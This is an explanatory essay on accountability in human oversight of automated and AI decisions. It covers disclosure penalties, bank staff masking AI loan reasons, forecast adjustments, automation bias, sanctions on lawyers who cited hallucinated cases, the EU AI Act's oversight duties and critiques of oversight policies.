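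If disclosing AI use brings a penalty and silence usually doesn't, the most honest employees are penalized most. Reif and colleagues warn that people may also become less willing to share good ways of using AI. Secrecy also weakens process accountability, because a supervisor who doesn't know that a chatbot drafted a decision won't ask what the officer checked. It could also help maintain the penalty, because if people hide their successes with AI, their colleagues will mostly hear about its failures. These experiments did not test that possibility.

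### When everyone else uses AI

Whether using or refusing AI looks odd should depend partly on what colleagues usually do. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) examined this in *Would I regret being different?*, a study of 245 people in the United Kingdom. Participants imagined being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. The new employee could consult a senior analyst or an AI tool such as ChatGPT, and had seen which one was the usual choice of either colleagues or a superior.

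Participants then read which source the employee had used and that the client was disappointed with the report. They imagined themselves in the employee's position and rated the employee's regret on a five-point scale. The table gives the average ratings for the eight versions of the story.

| Employee's choice | What others usually did | Others were colleagues | Other was a superior |
|---|---|---|---|
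| Used AI | Asked an analyst | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Used AI | Used AI | 3.82 | 4.01 |
| Asked an analyst | Used AI | 3.10 | 3.42 |
| Asked an analyst | Asked an analyst | 3.13 | 3.28 |

People regretted using AI more than asking the analyst, by 0.89 points on average. To see how the norm changes this, let A be 1 if the employee used AI and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if using AI was the norm. After adjusting for sex, age and education, Kornowicz and colleagues' statistical model gives

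extra regret = 1.14A + 0.06N − 0.52AN

The baseline is an employee who asks the analyst in a workplace where everyone does. Where asking an analyst was normal, using AI added 1.14 points of regret. Where using AI was normal, it added 0.62 points compared with asking the analyst (1.14 − 0.52). A norm in favour of AI therefore reduced the added regret but did not eliminate it.

Refusing AI where everyone else used it added only 0.06 points of regret, indistinguishable from zero. The paper reports that going against the norm increases regret by 0.25 points on average, but that average combines an increase of about 0.46 for people who used AI with almost none for people who asked the analyst. This average effect is essentially the same finding as the weaker regret under an AI norm, so the two results should not count as separate evidence.

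Kornowicz and colleagues expected more regret when the norm came from a superior than when it came from colleagues. The difference was 0.16 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.106). This test does not directly show whether a boss's example is more powerful, because a powerful example could increase regret among people who ignore it and reduce regret among those who follow it, and the two effects would cancel out. But the averages in the table show no sign of a stronger effect from superiors, since departing from the norm added roughly 0.24 points when colleagues had set it and 0.22 when a superior had.

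Participants also explained the employee's choice. Those whose employee had used AI mentioned speed and not wanting to bother an expert more often, reasons that a disappointed client may find weak. When AI was the norm but the employee had asked the analyst, some participants blamed the analyst, which suggests that employees who ignore the office's preferred tool can still shift blame to a human adviser.

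The experiment measured how much regret participants imagined feeling about a choice that the story had made for them. Regret is not a social penalty, though fear of it might influence what people do. Every version of the story ended badly, so the results might differ for an employee whose report succeeded. According to Kornowicz and colleagues, earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu found that breaking a norm mattered more than using AI, and that people could come to prefer an algorithm once it was normal. Those experiments concerned medicine and sports bets, so which of the two matters more seems to depend on the kind of decision.

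#### A boss who wants AI and colleagues who don't

Seeing a superior use AI is different from being told to use it. Kornowicz and colleagues deliberately gave no sign that the superior approved or disapproved of either choice, so their experiment provides little evidence about employers that require AI use or count how often each employee opens the program. Such an employer could penalize refusal in performance reviews, even if refusing caused no regret.

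*How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour*, a 2026 paper, suggests that coworkers may penalize employees for using AI even in organizations that encourage it. This is an inference from earlier findings, but a reasonable one, because a manager's instruction explains why somebody used AI without showing that they worked hard. An employee could then face opposite demands from their manager and coworkers, and might use AI enough to satisfy the manager while saying little about it to coworkers.

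*Inspired or entitled?*, also from 2026, argues that observers will learn less from knowing who uses AI as the tools become standard. Colleagues will still react to what AI-assisted workers produce, and their reactions will depend on how interdependent their tasks are. A worker once seen as lazy for using AI might come to annoy colleagues by outperforming them.

### Defending a decision that AI made

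Some employees cannot choose whether to use AI and have to explain the system's decisions to people who may be angry about them. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *'Let Me Explain'*, describe the field research behind Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026). They observed and interviewed people at three companies over several years, so their evidence covers what people did as well as their opinions.

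In each company, managers had given AI a decision that experts used to make. The experts could not easily overrule the AI's decisions and often did not understand them, but still had to present them to the people they served, whom the researchers call clients.

| Company | Who explained to whom | Did clients see the expertise as unique? | Contact | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bank | Loan consultants to customers | Yes | Mostly one-off | Hid the AI's reasons |
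| Seed producer | Seed sorters to supply chain managers | Yes | Continuous | Hid them, then learned to interpret them |
| Consumer goods firm | Recruiters to senior managers | No | Continuous | Displayed the AI's results, then adjusted them |

The bank's system produced a page of reasons for each rejected loan. Consultants sometimes found these baffling, such as an "unstable financial situation" for someone with a good income and no debts. They kept the screen turned away from customers and gave reasons of their own. One consultant said it was convenient to cite inflation or new income thresholds, and added, "How should the customer know?" They did this because they worried that customers would no longer need them if they admitted that a computer had decided.

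The researchers call this masking, and it defeats much of the purpose of asking for an explanation. One customer heard that his credit history was to blame, and replied that he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about. The customer never learned the real reason, so he couldn't correct any mistake in it.

The consultants knew in advance that they would have to justify the decision, which usually helps judgement, but they had no decision left to make. They could improve only their explanation, and the easiest way was to make it sound like a banker's.

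The seed sorters started in the same way. They had judged seeds by eye and hand for decades, until the company introduced machines that sorted them using X-rays and other images. When asked why a machine had rejected a batch, sorters would mention colour or size, even if the machine had rejected it for something else. But the supply chain managers needed to know which country could use a batch, and they came back to complain that "colour" did not tell them.

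The sorters began studying the images and noticed patterns that might mean some plants would come up late. They met the managers every week, asked where each batch was going, and ran small research projects comparing the images with results in the field. The researchers call this enhancing, because the sorters added knowledge the system had not supplied. Managers came to rely on them more, and sometimes used their explanations to reject buyers' complaints and refuse refunds. This shows that the explanations were persuasive, but a confident misreading of an image could also defeat a complaint, so the comparisons with field results are needed to judge whether the explanations were correct.

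Unlike the bankers, the recruiters had an audience that had never much respected their judgement. Senior managers thought they could judge candidates better from their own business experience, and one complained after an interview that the applicant should never have passed the first round. When an AI tool began selecting candidates from personality scores, the recruiters presented its graphs and scores to the managers as objective facts, although some privately had no idea how the tool had chosen the traits it displayed. Like the borrowers who preferred an algorithm's house valuation, they hoped to benefit from the technology's reputation for impartiality. They later turned to calibrating, or refining the tool's outputs by technical means.

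So being associated with AI threatened the standing of people whose expertise was already respected, and promised to raise the standing of people whose expertise was not. Three companies are too few to establish this as a rule, and they differed in more than their clients. For example, none had both doubtful clients and brief contact with them. But the clients' reactions suggest why masking lasted at the bank but not at the seed producer. A dissatisfiedborrower said "I guess you know best" and considered trying another bank, while a dissatisfied supply chain manager complained in the next meeting.

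## Do formal rules and penalties make people check automated output?

A borrower who suspects that his bank is hiding the real reason for a rejection can do little except try another bank. The bank's managers, a court or a legislature could require the consultant to disclose that reason and punish her if she didn't. Such rules can create an audience where there was none, or give an existing one some power. But they can also lead people to fill in a form or sign a statement without checking the system's output any more carefully.

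### Writing down a reason

Perhaps the simplest rule is to make people write down why they overruled the system. Sales forecasting is a good place to study this rule because companies can later compare the forecasts with actual sales. Software predicts demand for each product from past sales, and staff then adjust the figures for things the software doesn't account for, such as a coming promotion.

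Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. Staff had adjusted 75 per cent of them, often by tiny amounts, as if to show that they were still doing their job. At three of the companies, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. The fourth, a retailer, was really estimating how much stock to hold. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones mostly wasted time. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, and banning upward adjustments would have raised the improvement to over 20 points.

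Fildes and Goodwin think large forecast adjustments do better than small ones because staff make them only when they have good information, knowing that senior managers may ask questions if a big change goes badly wrong. Requiring a written reason could make staff similarly careful about small changes. Aschauer and colleagues credit Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 research with finding that forecasters who had to explain their adjustments in writing made fewer and smaller ones.

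That research is limited as evidence about the rule itself. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, in which Fildes and Goodwin recommend written justifications, draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies. Companies strict enough to demand reasons may also differ from others in their software or training. Companies also seem to follow the rule less often than they claim. In the survey, 69 per cent of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

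An earlier experiment by Goodwin (2000) gives better evidence of cause and effect. It tested three ways to stop people from making needless changes to a reliable statistical forecast. People's forecasts were more accurate when they had to record a reason for any change, and also when the statistical forecast was the default and they had to ask explicitly to change it. Asking for the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast was less successful. Since the default helped without anyone having to give a reason, some of the benefit of written reasons may come from the inconvenience of recording them.

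People also find it easy to think of reasons. Fildes and Goodwin give an example from December 2003, when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture. The price of US Treasury bonds rose, then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News used the capture to explain both movements. Forecasters who can explain a sales graph this way will always have a reason to record. The record becomes more useful if somebody later compares the reasons with the actual sales, which Fildes and Goodwin recommend doing without an atmosphere of blame.

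#### Why agreement needs a reason too

A rule that requires reasons only for overruling the system makes it easier to agree. In the threshold model, this added burden means a worker must be surer that the system is wrong before she acts on her doubts. The rule also limits what her supervisor can review. He can see when her reasons for overruling a score were poor, but if she wrongly accepts a score, her file contains no reasoning for him to question.

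This bias does little harm when people overrule the system too often, as the forecasters did. It is more dangerous in the benefits office if the fraud score regularly counts family loans as wages. Officers there can suspend the claim with one click without opening the sister's letter, but they have to write a paragraph if they read it and decide to pay.

If officers also had to give reasons for agreeing with the score, they could no longer save time by agreeing, and their supervisors could review both kinds of decision. But with an accurate system, most of the extra writing would concern cases where the score was right. Officers might soon paste in the same sentence every time, such as "score above 80, no contrary evidence found".

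An agency could limit the burden by asking for reasons in a random tenth of all cases, chosen after the decision, so that officers would have to be ready to explain any of them. It could also ask a question that officers can't answer without looking at the file, such as which document best supports the opposite decision. Researchers don't seem to have compared rules like these with a rule that requires reasons only for overrides, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

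### Extra work for people who flag an error

The experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report* tests more directly what happens when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement, such as that a firm emitted 533 tonnes in 2020. Participants marked the statement as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they chose "incorrect".

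The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions themselves, so they knew where every error was. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Participants who had to type a correction flagged fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. The abstract of *Bias in the Loop*, as published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026, mentions only these two results. But the same participants also flagged fewer correct figures by mistake, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent. Accuracy did not differ after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors.

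The extra step therefore made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI but no less accurate overall. They raised fewer mistaken objections and missed more of the AI's errors, much like forecasters who raise fewer false alarms but miss more weapons programmes. Some may have looked for the right figure, found that the AI had already given it, and withdrawn their objection. Others may just have wanted to avoid typing. An employer could reasonably accept this trade-off if the two errors were equally harmful, but a false alarm usually takes a few minutes of a colleague's time, while an unnoticed error can end up in a published report.

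The participants also typed a number rather than justifying a decision, and nobody was going to question them, so the experiment separates effort from accountability. Requiring written reasons involves both, and they may have opposite effects, with the writing discouraging people from flagging an error and the expectation of being questioned encouraging them to look for one.

Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but this made no consistent difference to their performance. Knowledge seems to have mattered much more. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors where a digit was wrong, but 31 per cent of those they could recognize only by understanding the rules for counting emissions, which a stiffer penalty would not have taught them.

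### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, including names, dates and quotations, and lawyers have repeatedly cited them in filings. American courts could already punish these lawyers under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it. The duty is clear, checking is easy, and the penalties are public, so if formal sanctions ever make people check automated output, they should do so in this case.

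The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. According to Charlotin's online database *AI Hallucination Cases*, a passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge they had falsely named as an author.

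Penalties since then have varied widely. The table draws on the database, an analysis of it by the legal-data vendor Vaquill, and National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

| Case | Decided | Penalty | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca | June 2023 | $5,000 | Defended the invented cases |
| People v. Crabill | November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served | Blamed an intern |
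| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204.38 | Deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims they supported |
| Fletcher v. Experian | February 2026 | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming |
| Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue | February and October 2026 | Client lost by default; lawyer to pay $38,877.59 | Cited more invented cases after a warning |
| Lnu v. Blanche | June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court | Did not disclose AI use when correcting the errors |

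Some courts impose milder penalties. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. In a harsher case, reported in *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations* (Muyskens, 2026), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused in November 2026 to reconsider sanctions that included attorney fees and removing a Californian lawyer from the case.

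The typical fine is small. Vaquill counted 158 entries for American lawyers with a sum of money attached, and the median was $3,000, including awards of legal fees. A fine of that size may deter little. In a rough example with invented figures, if a brief cites 60 cases and each takes five minutes to look up, checking them all takes five hours, worth $1,500 at $300 an hour. The fine alone would justify that work only if an unchecked brief had at least a 50% chance of leading to a fine.

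Lawyers risk more than a fine. A suspension stops them from earning, and Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer caught in this way has his credibility "in tatters", even if he wins the case. For many, the damage to their reputation is probably the greater threat.

#### What the penalties reward

The last column of the table mostly describes what lawyers did after somebody noticed the problem. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed lesser sanctions if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a similar choice by a magistrate judge in Delaware, who found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

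Leniency for an honest admission makes sense, because people who have committed themselves to a position tend to defend it, which wastes the court's time. But leniency mainly gives lawyers a reason to confess once they are caught. A lawyer who plans to apologise quickly can expect a fairly light penalty, and so has less reason to check the output beforehand.

In *Flycatcher*, a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked its 60 citations, 14 of which were to cases that did not exist. The judge held that submitting cases without reading them would have been enough to break Rule 11. This is process accountability because it concerns whether the lawyer did the checking, and it would apply equally to a lawyer whose unread citations all happened to be real.

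The lawyer in that case seems to have thought he was checking. Others may rely on research tools made for lawyers, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues that found such tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. A firm that bans ChatGPT and buys one of these tools still needs someone to look up the cases the tool cites.

Formal penalties can also fall on the wrong person. The client in *Flycatcher* lost the lawsuit by default judgment despite not having written the briefs. A signature guarantees little if the signer never saw the document. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes another New York case, in which a lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorized. One filing still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text".

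#### Reading the rising count

The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would deter other professionals from making the same mistake, but he later called that assumption naive. When Willison (2025) wrote about Charlotin's database in May 2025, it listed 116 cases. By 17 May 2026 it listed 1,455, and Vaquill reports that on 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, 1,492 of them American.

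The database's 2,184 entries are decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. Many of the people involved represented themselves. Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

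It would be easy to conclude that the penalties have failed. But the number of recorded cases depends on several things besides how careful lawyers are:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share of those that a court discovers and writes about

Courts can expose more invented citations even as the rate of careless filings falls. In a hypothetical example, lawyers write 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 4 per cent contain an invented citation, and courts expose a tenth of those, or 40 cases. Two years later, lawyers write 100,000 such filings, 2 per cent contain an invented citation, and courts expose a fifth of those, or 400 cases.

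Both other factors have very likely grown. More lawyers use AI than in 2023, and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases. Charlotin has built an automated checker that finds them. Some penalties also reward detection. Eslinger (2026), in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, reports that the *Flycatcher* award went to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. Such awards could make lawyers more careful and still increase the number of recorded cases for several years, because they give opponents a reason to check.

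The count does not show that penalties work either, only that they have not eliminated the problem. Individual cases show that penalties sometimes fail to deter even people who have already received one. In the New York case with the shared login, the court imposed a financial penalty on the plaintiff and its lawyer in September 2025, referred the lawyer for discipline and restricted further motions. The plaintiff still filed a flurry of motions, and in June 2026 the court found signs of AI fabrication in nearly all of them. Cases like this one are bound to attract attention, but the database does not record lawyers who read about *Mata* and now look up every citation.

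Researchers could get a better measure by drawing a random sample of filings from each year, regardless of whether anyone had complained about them, and looking up every citation. This would give a rate instead of a count. They could also compare courts with different rules. UNC Law Library describes a state that amended its court rules in 2026 to make filers verify that the authorities they cite exist, while the federal appeals court in *Fletcher* considered a certification rule for AI and declined to adopt one. If invented citations became rarer in courts that adopted such rules than in courts that didn't, the rules would be a plausible cause.

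### A legal duty to oversee

Courts punish lawyers after a mistake. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead tries to ensure that someone checks the output from the start in uses it classes as high-risk.

Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk systems and mostly binds providers, the companies that develop them. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Article 26 binds deployers, the organizations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

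Neither duty applies yet. Both were to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in certain sensitive areas, including hiring, policing and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A program that recommends suspending benefit claims would probably belong to the first group. Until the duties apply, nobody can observe whether they make officials check more.

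In the hiring experiment, a warning about the system's errors increased checking more reliably than a message about legal responsibility. The part of Article 14 about limits and automation bias may therefore be more useful than simply assigning someone a duty.

The Act's penalties also fall on organizations, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties. A benefits officer would not pay these fines. They could give her employer a reason to care whether she has time to read the file, but they don't by themselves lead her to expect that anyone will ask what she found.

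#### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people cannot perform the oversight such rules require. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The policies rely on officials to tell good advice from bad and overrule the bad. The research suggests that people often cannot do this, and that their interventions may make decisions worse or more biased.

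Green thinks these policies can do harm as well as fail. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing out that a human has the final say, and when something goes wrong, the official using the algorithm takes the blame while those who bought it escape scrutiny. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to justify that choice and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and he would give the public a chance to review both.

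Defenders of oversight can reply that people often fail for reasons a rule can correct. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* who missed the harder errors lacked knowledge, which an employer can teach. The people who had 30 seconds to judge each hotel review lacked time, and the consultants at the German bank lacked authority. A law can require knowledge, time and authority. Article 26 already lists competence and authority, but it covers time only if time counts as part of the "necessary support".

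This reply is convincing when the overseer has access to evidence of an error. An officer with an hour, some training and the power to pay a claim can find the sister's letter. The reply is weaker when people have no better information than the algorithm. More time would not have helped much with the fake hotel reviews, and most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than it would have done. For tasks like these, Green's objection still applies even if the employer provides everything the Act requires.

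An agency can find out which kind of task it has by mixing files with known errors into its officers' normal work and counting how many errors they catch. If they catch few, it can add training or time and test again. An agency that did this before buying the system would produce the evidence Green asks for, so the reply and his proposal are closer than they first appear. They still differ on what should happen if officers keep missing the errors. Green's proposal would let the public refuse the system, while Article 26 requires only that the agency assign capable people to oversee it.

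### Screens that make people feel less accountable

Article 14 also requires suitable interface tools, since an interface can affect how people oversee a system. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that an interface can also weaken users' sense of accountability. Most of her examples are military or medical.

Cummings's central idea is the moral buffer, a psychological distance that an interface can put between people and the harm they do. Distance alone seems to matter. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. She reports that 70 per cent refused when they could see that person, but only 35 per cent when the person was somewhere else. Someone who redirects a missile from 1,000 miles away sees even less of the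 result.

An interface can add to this distance by making the computer seem to be in charge. When automation acts on its own and gives little feedback, people start to treat it as an independent agent. Pilots, for example, ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight computer. In one small study that Cummings cites, 29 computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors, although they presumably knew how the machines worked. An operator who thinks this way can blame the computer, so she may feel that less of the decision needs her attention.

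Cummings illustrates the danger with APACHE, a tool that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it. But if its estimates keep proving accurate, overworked staff may come to follow them as a rule, and a doctor could tell herself that the computer had decided to turn off the life support. Small design details may also contribute. Cummings objects to a planning tool for military missions whose help feature appeared as a cheerful cartoon dog, because it made planning people's deaths feel like a game.

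Her argument is plausible, but she did not test it. Milgram varied how close people were to their victim, but he did not use a computer interface, and nobody measured whether the dog made planners less careful. She also overstates a result from Skitka's flight experiment, in which 39 of 40 students followed at least one wrong instruction. She writes that those 39 almost always followed wrong instructions.

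A small later study supports part of the argument. In *Accountability-Aware Design of Voice User Interfaces for Home Appliances*, Kianzad, Kim and colleagues showed 15 people videos of a voice-controlled washing machine that got the laundry wrong. In some versions the machine chose the programme itself, and in others it gave the user options or instructions. Participants were more satisfied with the more automated versions but also considered the machine more accountable for the result. They considered it less accountable when it gave reasons for its recommendations. The study recorded opinions about hypothetical situations, so it doesn't show that people check a machine's work when it explains itself, but it suggests that a designer can shift where users place the blame.

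Many features that Cummings criticizes also directly make automated output harder to check. She describes how US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. An operator could feel entirely accountable and still have no chance to find the mistake. Punishing that operator afterwards would not have given the next one more time to check.

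Cummings's main practical suggestion is to involve as few people as possible in each decision, to limit social loafing. She adds that people can also lean on the computer as if it were another member of the group. Skitka's experiment with pairs gives her some support. The AI Act instead requires a second person for one especially sensitive use, identifying people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, Article 14 forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it. They must do so separately, whereas Skitka's pairs worked together. If the system also records each person's verdict by name, neither can assume that the other checked the match.
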